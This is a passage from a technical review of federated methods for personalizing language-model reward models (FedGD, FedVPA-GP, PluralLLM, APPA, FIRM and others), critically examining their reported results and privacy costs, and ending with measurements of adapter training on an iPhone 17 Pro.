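FedGD uses 400 rounds in total, so the fair comparison is with 400 rounds of plain FedAvg. The table shows accuracy after 10 and 80 local steps, in percent:

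| Starting model | Equal groups, 10 steps | 80 steps | Unequal groups, 10 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adapter | 50.0 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 58.7 |
| FedBiscuit | 66.9 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| Separate central models, true groups | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| FedAvg | 92.5 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| FedGD | 94.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

With unequal groups, the longer training raised plain FedAvg from 61.8% to 90.6% after ten local steps. FedGD's advantage shrank to under two points, and it disappeared when clients took 80 steps.

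Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows federated training rather than preventing it. Their explanation of the failure doesn't predict this recovery, because the majority still outnumbered the minority three to one in round 400 and should have kept pulling the model to its side. If the shared model swings from round to round depending on which clients are sampled, round 200 may have been a bad moment to stop. They report results from a single random seed, so this swing is a guess. Testing the model at several neighbouring rounds, or repeating the run with other seeds, would show how much of the gap between 61.8% and 92.4% comes from imbalance.

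FedBiscuit's low scores are weak evidence against grouping because its models may have been undertrained. Kim and colleagues kept its original update rule, which changes each group's model very little per round. With equal groups, FedBiscuit's models were right on 69% of pairs before fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the separate central models. A shared starting model did at least as well as models built with perfect knowledge of the groups, which is better evidence that separate models are unnecessary.

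### Thirty-four real annotators

The simulated clients always follow their rules, and the pairs differ mainly in the style being tested. Real preferences are messier, so Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 34 Reddit TL;DR annotators, who had made 144,502 choices in total, an average of about 4,250 each.

| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After 80 steps | After 240 steps | Spread between clients at 240 steps |
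|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adapter | 51.2% | 52.1% | 54.6% | ±7.7 |
| One central model | 58.1% | 57.1% | 61.0% | ±6.7 |
| FedBiscuit | 59.1% | 58.5% | 57.1% | ±5.8 |
| FedAvg | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.0% | ±9.1 |
| FedGD | 60.6% | 61.7% | 64.4% | ±6.8 |

FedGD's final score is 1.4 points higher than FedAvg's. With 50 test pairs per annotator, that is a difference of 24 pairs out of 1,700, again with one seed. Sampling error alone is more than a point for each score, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

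FedGD also scored higher than FedAvg with two larger base models, 70.3% to 68.5% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 72.4% to 71.5% with Gemma-2B. Its lead with all three base models makes a small real advantage more likely than the first result alone would, but the three comparisons are not independent because they use the same 34 people.

Even if FedGD's advantage is real, it may have little to do with opposing preferences cancelling out. FedAvg's shared model starts at 60.8% here, well above chance, which suggests that these annotators agree more often than they disagree. The cancellation argument depends on large opposing camps, and there is no sign of them. FedGD could be doing better because it gives each group equal weight, which limits the influence of the few annotators with the most data.

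Personalization adds much less than it did in the simulation. Fine-tuning improves FedAvg's model by 2.2 points with the smallest base model and by only 0.2 with Gemma-2B. For these annotators, a better base model helps several times as much as personalization does, since replacing the smallest base model with Gemma-2B raises FedGD's final accuracy by eight points.

The user with 20 preference pairs also has far less data than the clients in either experiment. Each simulated client had about 1,200 training pairs, and ten local steps with batches of 16 used at most 160 of them. Ten such steps on her 20 pairs would go through them eight times, so the model would be more likely to memorize them. Kim and colleagues tested only clients from the pool that had trained the shared model, so they don't show how quickly a new user could adapt it.

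## FedVPA-GP, a reward model conditioned on a summary of each user

FedGD's shared model becomes personal only after the phone trains it further, and a user with 20 preference pairs provides little training data. FedVPA-GP (Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior) needs no training on a new user's phone. Koo and colleagues use federated training to build an encoder, a small network that turns a user's preference pairs into a vector of 32 numbers, and a selector that takes this vector as an extra input. A new user's phone only has to run her preference pairs through the base model and the encoder once.

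### A vector inferred from comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed the idea for training on a central server. Variational preference learning (VPL) works in three steps:

1. The user labels a few pairs. Poddar and colleagues imagine a survey of two to eight questions from a fixed list.
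2. The encoder reads the labelled pairs together and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the user's vector z. A large variance means that the pairs say little about that number.
3. The reward model joins z to its internal representation of a new answer and outputs a score r(x, y, z).

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback with two kinds of simulated user, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagree. A shared reward model built on GPT-2 was right 49.8% of the time, and VPL was right 74.8% of the time. With four kinds of user, the shared model was right 53.5% of the time and VPL 61.5%. VPL still did better than a shared model when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong. In a simulated robot task, choosing the most informative questions halved how many a user had to answer, but they didn't try this with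 language models.

### The objective, term by term

Koo and colleagues apply VPL to a binary selector like the one in FedBis. The selector computes a raw score, or logit, for each of the letters A and B, and the user's vector adjusts both:

logits(A, B | z) = base logits(A, B) + f(z)

Here f is a small network that turns the 32 numbers into one adjustment for A and one for B. Each client minimizes

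loss = −E[log p(correct letter | A, B, z)] + β · KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + λ · L_orth

- The first term is the ordinary selector loss, averaged over vectors drawn from q(z), the distribution that the encoder outputs.
- The second term penalizes q(z) for differing from a reference distribution p(z), called the prior. In plain VPL the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 for every number. The penalty stops the encoder from giving each user an arbitrary vector that means nothing for anyone else. Its weight β is 0.01.
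- The third term, with weight λ = 1, pulls each client's vector towards one of a few shared points.

Training lasts 50 rounds, and the server averages the clients' copies of the encoder, f and the selector's adapter. It then uses the selector to train the policy as in FedBis, except that the selector and the policy both receive a client's vector, so one policy could write different answers for different users.

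The additions have only about 0.9 million weights, and a round takes only 1.18 times as long as with FedDPO. Each client also sends the server the mean and variance of its vector, which take up 256 bytes and give the server a summary of that individual user.

### Posterior collapse

The encoder can avoid the penalty entirely by outputting the prior for every user. The vector then carries no information about the user, so the selector treats all users alike. This failure is called posterior collapse because q(z) is known in statistics as the posterior.

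Suppose one number in a user's vector has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. Its divergence from the standard prior is

½(2² + 0.25 − log 0.25 − 1) ≈ 2.3

Suppose also that this number lowers her loss by 0.2 on each pair. With β = 1, the total reduction is larger than the penalty if she has 500 pairs, where it is 100, but smaller if she has five, where it is only 1. Koo and colleagues argue that this effect is partly responsible for collapse, because the penalty dominates when a client has little data.

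The paper's settings don't fit the argument well. With β at 0.01, the penalty in this example is 0.023, less than the saving on a single pair. Clients also recompute the penalty for every batch, so the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on how many pairs a client has.

Differences between clients seem a better explanation. A central server trains on users with opposite tastes, and only the vector can account for their different choices. A client has only one user's choices, so it can fit them by changing the shared adapter without using the vector.

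Collapse also happens without federation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL centrally on data from the four kinds of UltraFeedback user. The vector collapsed with both Llama models they tested, at all three penalty weights. With the smaller model, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, against 57.1% for an ordinary reward model. On data from two kinds of user, VPL collapsed at the lowest penalty weight but not at the middle one, so a heavy penalty can't be the only cause. Kim and Kim suggest that collapse happens because real comparisons are noisy and hard to compress, and because the reward model can already explain most choices from the text. Poddar and colleagues had set the penalty to zero in their UltraFeedback tests.

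Kim and Kim also devised a check that swaps the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's pairs, creating an imaginary user with the opposite taste. A working encoder gives the imaginary user a vector with the opposite sign, while a collapsed one gives the real and imaginary users the same vector. Training the encoder to pass the check, along with two changes to the network, raised accuracy on the four-user data from 57.0% to 61.6%.

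### A prior from other clients, and two prototypes

FedVPA-GP's first remedy replaces the standard prior with a mixture of other clients' distributions:

p(z) = Σ_j w_j · N(z; μ_j, σ_j²)

N is the normal distribution, and μ_j and σ_j² are the mean and variance that client j reported in the previous round. Each client learns its own weights w_j. The Gumbel-Softmax method in the system's name adds random noise to these weights during training but still lets the client improve them by gradient steps.

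In the example above, suppose half of the other clients have the same distribution as the user and half are centred on −2. With equal weights, her penalty falls from 2.3 to log 2, about 0.7. If she gives all the weight to the clients who resemble her, it falls to zero. The prior therefore lets groups of users stay separate, but it can't create that separation, because if everyone else's vector has collapsed, the mixture penalizes her for differing from them.

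With 100 clients, the weights also get little training. Ten clients take part in each round, so over 50 rounds a client trains with any particular peer's distribution less than once on average.

The second remedy does create separation. The server keeps two prototypes, which are points in the space of vectors, and assigns each client to one of them by clustering the clients' average vectors into equal groups. Each client then adds this loss:

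L_orth = ‖z − p_k‖² + γ ‖PPᵀ − I‖²

The first part pulls the client's vector towards its assigned prototype p_k. The second part keeps the prototypes from merging. P is the matrix whose rows are the prototypes, and I is the identity matrix, so the second part is zero when the prototypes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Koo and colleagues plot the vectors during training. Under FedVPL, their federated version of plain VPL, vectors from the two kinds of client stay mixed, while under FedVPA-GP they form separate clusters. The plot is good evidence that the encoder can distinguish the two kinds of client, but weaker evidence of better predictions, because the loss pulls vectors into two clusters whether or not the selector uses them. In one of Kim and Kim's tests, 88% of the numbers in VPL's vector varied between users, yet VPL was barely more accurate than an ordinary reward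 model (62.4% against 62.3%).

### Win rates on HH-RLHF

Half of the clients held HH-RLHF pairs about helpfulness and half held pairs about harmlessness. A GPT-4o model compared the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained policy. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy, in percent, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it:

| Base model | Clients | FedDPO | FedBiscuit | FedVPL | FedVPA-GP |
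|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 10 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 48.9 / 75.1 | 62.2 / 84.6 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 100 | 41.5 / 67.2 | 42.3 / 69.4 | 53.1 / 77.3 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 10 | 52.3 / 83.1 | 51.7 / 82.5 | 66.8 / 89.2 | 73.2 / 96.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 100 | 41.2 / 75.3 | 43.4 / 76.1 | 53.3 / 80.4 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

FedVPA-GP performs best in every comparison, and its lead is wide on Gemma-2B with 100 clients. In that setting, FedDPO and FedBiscuit score below 50% on helpfulness, which means training made the policy less helpful.

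FedVPA-GP's helpfulness results are not robust when more clients share the same data, although Koo and colleagues describe the method as robust in that setting. With Gemma-2B, it loses 13 points on helpfulness when the number of clients rises from 10 to 100, while FedBiscuit loses 8.

With Gemma-2B and 100 clients, FedVPL beats FedBiscuit by 10 points on helpfulness, which is more than half of FedVPA-GP's lead over FedBiscuit. This is puzzling because, if FedVPL's vector had collapsed, it should behave like a single shared selector and score about as well as FedBiscuit. Either the vector hadn't fully collapsed, or part of the gain doesn't come from personalization. FedBiscuit may also have had too little training, because Koo and colleagues list only a tenth as many rounds as Wu and colleagues used.

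The judging adds more uncertainty. The appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the default judge and a limit of 30 prompts per evaluation. Unless Koo and colleagues pooled many evaluations, a 60% win rate would have a standard error of about nine points, far more than the reported margins of one to three. Still, FedVPA-GP leads in every row, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. The trained policy's answer always appeared as answer A, so a judge that favours the first answer would raise every method's score.

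### New clients and uneven groups

Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients and held back ten others to imitate users who join late. These held-back clients ran the encoder on their own labelled pairs without changing any weights.

| Method | Training clients | New clients |
|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 47.3 / 79.3 | 47.6 / 78.4 |
| FedVPL | 56.2 / 83.8 | 49.3 / 75.2 |
| FedVPA-GP | 65.3 / 94.3 | 63.2 / 91.2 |

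FedVPA-GP loses only two or three points, while FedVPL loses most of its advantage over FedBiscuit. This result is attractive for phones because running an encoder takes much less memory than training. But the new clients came from the same two groups as the old ones, so the encoder only had to recognize a familiar kind of data. It had learned to separate helpfulness pairs from harmlessness pairs, and its vector may not capture what matters to a user who cares about warmth. Koo and colleagues also didn't test how few pairs are enough.

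FedVPA-GP was also tested with unequal groups, using Qwen-2 and ten clients. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, it scored 68.3% on helpfulness and 87.2% on harmlessness, against 51.2% and 70.2% for FedBiscuit. With the proportions reversed, it scored 64.9% and 90.3%, against 44.2% and 78.2%. In both cases, FedVPA-GP's score on the minority group's measure stayed within about two points of its score with equal groups.

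Koo and colleagues credit the mixture prior, which lets minority clients give more weight to similar peers. But with two minority clients and five participants per round, each minority client has the other in its prior only about half the time. The prototypes should make matters worse, because the clustering still forces equal groups, so at least three of the eight majority clients must share a prototype with a minority client. Yet the scores barely change, which suggests that they depend little on which prototype a client gets.

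### Where the vector comes from when there is no label

VPL's encoder reads some of a user's pairs, and the reward model then predicts her choices on others. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the method in the same way. In FedVPA-GP's training algorithm, the encoder instead reads the very pair whose label the selector is about to predict. Its input is

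Δh = h_chosen − h_rejected

where h is the language model's internal state at the end of an answer. The client can't compute this difference without knowing which answer won.

The vector can therefore encode the label itself. The model reads answer B after answer A, so the two states probably contain traces of their order. From these, the encoder could learn whether it has received A minus B or B minus A, and f(z) could raise the logit of the correct letter. Training with Qwen-2 encourages this, because Koo and colleagues randomly remove the base logits half the time, which leaves the selector to choose from the vector alone. If A and B are preferred equally often, the vector can then help only by revealing the letter.

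No such difference exists when the server labels new answers from the policy, because nobody has chosen between them. The server's algorithm can take the vector from the data, a stored average for each client, or the encoder. Koo and colleagues state that this stage uses no personal preference labels, and the encoder needs a chosen and a rejected answer. That leaves the stored average, which each client computed from its own labelled pairs during training.

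A user's stored average is the same for every pair of answers, so the adjustment f(z) is too. Suppose the base logits put formal answers 1 ahead of warm ones, and the vector of a user who likes warm answers adds 2 to A's lead over B. The selector then correctly picks the warm answer by a margin of 1 when it is A, but wrongly picks the formal answer by a margin of 3 when that is A. Subtracting 2 instead makes the selector wrong only when the warm answer is A. No fixed adjustment makes it prefer warm answers in both orders, because the vector can only shift the choice towards A or B, regardless of which answer is warm. VPL's reward model avoids this problem by combining the vector with each answer before scoring it.

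If the code follows the published formula, the labels for a helpfulness client and a harmlessness client differ only in how strongly they favour answer A. In that case, the policy can't learn either client's preferences from the labels, and the higher win rates must have another cause. But the code may use the vector in a way the formula leaves out. A direct test would give the policy the same prompt with each client's vector and check whether the answers change as they should. Koo and colleagues write that their model can switch between the two modes, but they support this with plots of the vectors rather than a comparison of answers.

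### Two data sets and real people

The clients in this experiment represent two parts of the HH-RLHF data set rather than individual people. Annotators compared answers to ordinary requests in one part and answers to attempts to get harmful advice in the other. One shared model could serve both groups by using the conversation to tell the requests apart, scoring useful answers higher for ordinary requests and safe answers higher for dangerous ones. The experiment doesn't require any two clients to label the same pair of answers in opposite ways, which is the case a user vector is meant to handle.

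The evaluation doesn't require personalization either. For both measures, the judge is instructed to pick the answer that is "more helpful and harmless". A policy that improved in both respects for everyone would score well without any information about its user.

VPL has done poorly with real users. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on choices from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people in many countries. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL was right 58.1% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for one ordinary reward model shared by everyone. The shared model also trained on pairs that the benchmark's filter had removed, which may explain part of the gap.

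Real preferences may contain less individual variation for such a vector to capture. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a different method to fit a separate adjustment for each user. It recovered opposing tastes that the researchers had planted in PRISM's data, but its adjustments gave no reliable improvement on the unmodified data. According to the paper, such a result could mean either that personal tastes were absent or that the method failed to detect them. Similarly, Kim and colleagues got smaller gains from fine-tuning FedGD's model with real annotators than with simulated users.

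## Combining reward scores instead of model weights

In all the systems described so far, clients train model weights and send them to the server. A client can instead score answers that the server sends it and return only the scores. The server combines the clients' scores into one reward and trains the policy itself, so a phone never has to store or train the policy. The server needs a rule for combining scores that conflict.

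### PluralLLM, a predictor of group preferences

As in FedRLHF, a client can use a small model to predict its scores. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains such a model by federated averaging. The clients are countries, and the data come from 2,554 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, on topics such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, a country holds the share of its respondents who chose each option.

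The predictor is a small transformer from *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). It works in three steps:

1. Alpaca-7B, a language model, turns each question and one of its options into a vector.
2. The predictor reads some of a group's vectors together with their shares, and other vectors without shares.
3. It predicts the missing shares.

The predictor identifies the group from the examples in its input. It therefore needs no further training for a new group, only some questions that the group has already answered.

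Srewa and colleagues trained the predictor on 60% of the groups and tested it on the rest. By their measure, federated training converged after 634 rounds and central training after 1,180 epochs, so they describe federated training as 46% faster. But each client made six training passes per round, while the central run made one pass per group per epoch. By convergence, each group had contributed 3,804 passes in the federated run and 1,180 in the central one. The extra training may also explain why the federated predictor matched new groups' answers about 4% better, so it is safer to conclude only that averaging did no visible harm.

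Srewa and colleagues also measured how evenly the predictor served the groups, with a fairness index:

FI = 1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

Here μ is the mean of the groups' scores and σ is their standard deviation. The index was close to 1, its maximum, for both kinds of training. However, the measure is lenient, and two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 still have an index of 0.96.

### Minimum, maximum, average and adaptive weighting

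In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) then used these predictors to train a policy, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The policy reads a survey question and estimates either the share each option will get or the order of the options. Each country compares this answer with its own predictor's output and returns a score. The server combines the scores and updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

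Suppose three groups score two answers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Second answer | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The first answer gets the higher reward under the average and the maximum, and would also win a majority vote like FedBiscuit's. The second gets the higher reward under the minimum because the first suits group 3 so badly. The minimum and maximum each depend on a single score, so one false score can determine either.

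The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the policy has served badly so far. The server keeps a running score h_g for each group g and computes

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/0.1)

reward = log[ (1/N) Σ_g exp(α_g r_g) ]

where r_g is the group's score for the current answer and N is the number of groups. The exponents α_g r_g are small, so the result ranks answers much as a weighted average would. If the three groups have equal histories, each has a weight of 1/3 and the first answer wins. If group 3's running score is 0.06 below the others', its weight rises to 0.48 and the second answer wins. When the fairness index is at least 0.9, the server uses the plain average instead.

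The following results are for ranking the options when clients used the Borda score as their reward. This score gives credit for each correctly placed option, with the most credit for the top one.

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

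The adaptive rule did best on average and on fairness, but the plain average did slightly better for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule gave the worst-served country the highest score, about 0.61, but in their table 0.61 is the average over countries. The ranking of the rules also depends on the reward. When clients used Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, the maximum did best on average, on fairness and for the worst-served country.

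The rules differed much less when the policy estimated shares. With cosine similarity as the reward, the adaptive rule and the plain average gave the same results to two decimal places on most measures. This is likely because the fairness index was already 0.97 before PPO began, above the 0.9 threshold, so the adaptive rule probably acted as a plain average throughout.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) raised the threshold to 0.99 and repeated the comparison with three models, leaving out the maximum. The table shows how closely each policy's estimated shares matched the predictors' shares on the world survey, where 1 is a perfect match. The number before the slash is the average over countries, and the number after it is for the worst-served country.

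| Model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.824 / 0.809 |

Here the adaptive rule does best on both measures with every model. It does less well on OpinionQA, a survey of demographic groups in the United States. In the share-estimation task with Qwen, the minimum averaged 0.823, compared with 0.780 for the adaptive rule. In the ranking task, the minimum also gave slightly better results for the worst-off group with two of the three models.

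Using the minimum reward score across countries often fails to help the worst-served country, perhaps because the server takes the minimum separately for each answer. This favors whichever country is worst off on a given question, which can vary by question. The worst-country score instead averages each country's results over all questions before identifying the lowest.

*APPA*'s headline result is that its adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's score by 28% over plain averaging. In that test, a ranking task with Gemma, the worst country scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule. But the original model scored 0.434 before this training, so the adaptive rule improved on it by about 6%.

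The fairness results are also hard to interpret. With Gemma and Llama, averaging scored almost exactly 0.030 lower on the fairness index than taking the minimum, on all three similarity measures. Yet the gap between the average and the worst country was nearly the same under both rules. The constant difference in the index may come from how it was calculated.

A more basic limitation is that the same predictors supply both the rewards and the correct answers for the test. High scores therefore show that the policy agrees with the predictors, whose predictions may differ from what people in each country think. The countries also can't disagree very strongly, since a single set of shares per question scored 0.84 even for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be an easy case and that they tested only multiple-choice questions.

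### Routing between clients' reward models

Combining scores also lets clients use different kinds of reward model, whose weights a server could not average. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its three clients hold preference pairs about medical images, text in images and detailed descriptions. Each client trains a reward model with a different architecture and between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

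The clients upload their reward models, and each client downloads the full set. They then use federated averaging to train a router, a small network that reads an image, a question and an answer and gives each reward model k a weight α_k. The combined score is

R(x, y) = Σ_k α_k(x, y) R_k(x, y)

Finally, the server trains a 7-billion-parameter policy. To save time, it samples one reward model per answer at this stage instead of combining all three. It also keeps updating the router, because the policy's answers change during training.

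A language model judged the policy's answers, with these average scores:

| Reward used | Medical | Text in images | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single client's model | 7.52 | 8.21 | 7.11 |
| Random choice of model | 6.28 | 7.52 | 7.60 |
| Average of the three | 7.40 | 8.76 | 4.97 |
| Router | 8.25 | 8.73 | 7.73 |

The router's clearest advantage is on detailed descriptions, where the average did poorly. Lu and colleagues attribute that poor result to the weakest reward model. But choosing a model at random did almost as well as the router there. When all clients used the same architecture, the router beat Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule by 0.26 on medical images and 0.29 on text but trailed it by 0.10 on descriptions. In that setting, a reward model trained on all clients' pooled data did worse than ordinary federated averaging in all three areas. Pooled data would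 normally give the better model, so differences of a few tenths may mean little.

The scoring may also have a flaw, because the published formulas include no step that puts different reward models' scores on a common scale. A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to its other scores for the same prompt. If the router sends two answers to different reward models, one answer may win only because its reward model generally gives higher scores.

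Despite the title, the clients do share parameters, because every client has to run all three reward models to train the router. The models come to about 11 GB at two bytes per weight, and each client ends up with models trained on the other clients' private preferences. The clients differ in subject and in the quality of their models, so the experiment tests whether a router can find the right specialist, but not what happens when clients want opposite answers.

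### FIRM, balancing objectives inside each client

A single client can also have conflicting scores, for example when a more helpful answer is less safe. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2025), in *FIRM*, let each client resolve this conflict itself. The clients train the policy locally, as in FedRLHF, and return adapter weights rather than scores. Each client has one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and computes a separate gradient for each. Sending both gradients to the server would double the upload, so the client combines them into one update. It chooses weights λ_j, which add up to 1, to minimize

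‖Σ_j λ_j g_j‖² + β Σ_j λ_j²

where g_j is the gradient for objective j. The first term finds a direction that improves every objective, if there is one. The second term keeps the weights from changing too much in response to noise.

Suppose the gradients are (1, 0.1) for helpfulness and (1, −0.1) for harmlessness. Without the second term, each objective gets a weight of 0.5. If noise changes the helpfulness gradient to (1.02, 0.1), the weight on helpfulness falls to 0, and if noise changes it to (0.98, 0.1), the weight rises to 0.99. Two clients with the same goals could therefore train quite differently. With the second term included and β at 0.05, the weight on helpfulness is 0.36 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

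Nourzad and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B. With two clients and no second term, the clients' weights fluctuated erratically and the rewards were lower. With eight clients, FIRM became more helpful than a system in which the server chose one set of weights for everyone, and was about as harmless. *FIRM* also includes a convergence theorem in which a larger β always reduces the disagreement between clients. But a very large β makes all the weights equal, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer FIRM to fixed equal weights.

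In another test, half the clients used a different helpfulness model, and training went almost as well. Both models were meant to measure helpfulness, so the clients still had roughly the same objective. Nourzad and colleagues can also favour one objective by changing the second term, but this changes the shared policy for all clients. *FedMOA* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning tasks. Rewards for correct formatting soon reach their maximum while accuracy lags behind, so each client shifts weight towards accuracy.

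### What scores save and what they disclose

Scores take very little bandwidth. *APPA* updates its policy after every 96 answers, so at four bytes per score a client uploads 384 bytes per update, compared with 8 MB for FedDPO's adapter. Over five passes through the roughly 2,040 training questions of the world survey, a client would upload about 41 KB. FIRM saves much less because its clients still upload an adapter every round.

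These figures exclude the rounds of weight averaging needed to train the predictor beforehand. Clients must also respond about 100 times during training, and the server must wait for them before each update. With open-ended answers, a client would need to run Alpaca-7B on every new answer before scoring it. The survey avoids this because its options are fixed, so clients can compute their vectors once.

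A single reward score can reveal an opinion exactly, although *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that leakage stays small when only scores leave the client. Suppose the policy estimates that 100% of a group will answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and the group's predictor estimates 70%. The reward that *APPA* uses for the US groups is then 0.70, so the server learns the group's predicted share. This is harmless for a country whose survey results are public, but it could disclose a single person's political or religious view.

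Many scores together can reveal more. The closest evidence comes from federated distillation, where clients return their models' outputs on public examples. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, trained an image classifier on data with many cats and trucks. When they showed it horses, it gave "cat" an average probability of 22%. A server can use such biases to estimate the mix of classes in a client's private data, and Shi and colleagues could also detect whether particular records were in that data. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, showed that a server can train an approximate copy of a client's model from its outputs, even when the public examples are unrelated to the private data. These classifiers return a number for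 every class, while a reward model returns only one per answer, but a server that trains a policy collects thousands of rewards on answers its own model wrote.

Clients could disclose less by returning only which of two answers they prefer. Each reply would then carry at most one bit, by the reasoning in *TallyTrain* (2026). But the server would not learn how strong each preference is, which the minimum and the adaptive rule need. If the server averages the scores, secure aggregation could hide the individual ones, because an average requires only their sum. The sum would not be enough for the minimum or maximum, and the published adaptive rule has the server track each group's scores.

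### When the client is a group

A client in these experiments is usually a country, a demographic group or a specialist data set. Someone must first collect the members' answers in one place, so members have to trust whoever runs their client. The US groups also overlap, so a conservative Protestant man's answers would have to be on at least three clients. In the world survey, every country counts equally whatever its population, and a minority within a country influences the reward only through that country's overall answer shares.

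The method could in principle treat each person as a client. Zhao and colleagues tested their predictor on individual users as well as groups, and it outperformed the alternatives they tried, but in those tests they trained it centrally. In the federated experiments, each client had a group's combined answers to many survey questions. Those experiments don't show whether a predictor could reliably score new answers for one user with 20 preference pairs.

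## What an iPhone 17 Pro can train and send

The best measurements of training on a real phone come from Geyko and colleagues, who trained complete adapters for SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on an iPhone 17 Pro. They trained on product reviews rather than preference pairs, but time and energy depended almost entirely on how many tokens the phone processed, so we can roughly estimate the time and energy a federated round would take.

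### Fitting the model into 6 GB

The phone has 12 GB of memory, but iOS terminates any app that uses more than about 6 GB. At the usual 16 bits per weight, SmolLM3-3B would use all 6 GB before training began. Geyko and colleagues therefore store each weight as a 4-bit code. Each group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset, which are used to convert the codes back into ordinary numbers. This shrinks the model to about 1.7 GB.

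Activations take up much of the rest. In ordinary training, they brought peak memory to 4.7 GB for a 256-token example, and iOS killed the app at 512 tokens. Gradient checkpointing keeps only the input of each block and recomputes the other activations during the backward pass. With it, a 1,024-token example peaked at 4.1 GB, and training ran 15–23% slower.

The phone can also save one input for every K blocks. At 1,024 tokens, the measured peak closely follows

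memory in MB = 8.1 × 36/K + 282 × K + 3,610

where 36 is the number of blocks in the model. The first term is the saved inputs, and the second is the activations that the phone must rebuild at once. Saving every block's input (K = 1) gives about 4.2 GB, while K = 9 gives 6.2 GB, and iOS did terminate the app there. Even with checkpointing, an 8-billion-parameter model fitted only up to 256 tokens.

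A preference pair should also fit in memory, because two 500-token sequences, each holding the prompt and one answer, need about as much activation memory as one 1,000-token example. Wu and colleagues considered this load too heavy for users' devices, but it seems manageable on a new high-end iPhone.

Older phones need a method that uses less memory. Song and Tang (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, keep the compressed model and the saved inputs in the phone's storage and load the model one block at a time. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 256 tokens used 0.66 GB of memory, compared with 2.4 GB for Geyko and colleagues' model at the same length. Unpacking the weights slows training, taking up 32–43% of the forward pass and 13–24% of the backward pass.

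Song and Tang also tested MeZO, a method that skips the backward pass. It shifts the weights in a random direction and uses the change in loss to set the direction of the update. For most models it saved almost no further memory, and after 100,000 steps it still did worse than 1,000 steps of ordinary training.

### Where the time goes

Geyko and colleagues' adapter has less than 0.1% as many weights as the model, but the frozen model accounts for 93–96% of the time in each training step, so a smaller adapter saves very little time.

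Some of the training time came from a software fault. In the forward pass, the phone sums along a group of 64 weights that share a scale, so it can add up the products first and apply the scale once. In the backward pass, it sums across groups, so the scale changes at every weight and the phone needs a different GPU routine. Apple's MLX library contained a fast routine for this, but the routine had errors and the library never called it. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, training on a history of 405 reviews took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy. Only one of ten other libraries they checked in August 2026 had an equivalent, so the same phone would probably train more slowly with most other software.

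The adapter's position affects the phone's training speed more than its rank does. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 lowered the speed by 8–10%. Adapting only the last 18 of the 36 blocks raised the speed by 67–77%, because the backward pass can stop at the first adapted block. In a server test, that smaller adapter kept 88% of the accuracy gain measured across all questions, but only 64% of the average gain per user.

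### Heat and battery

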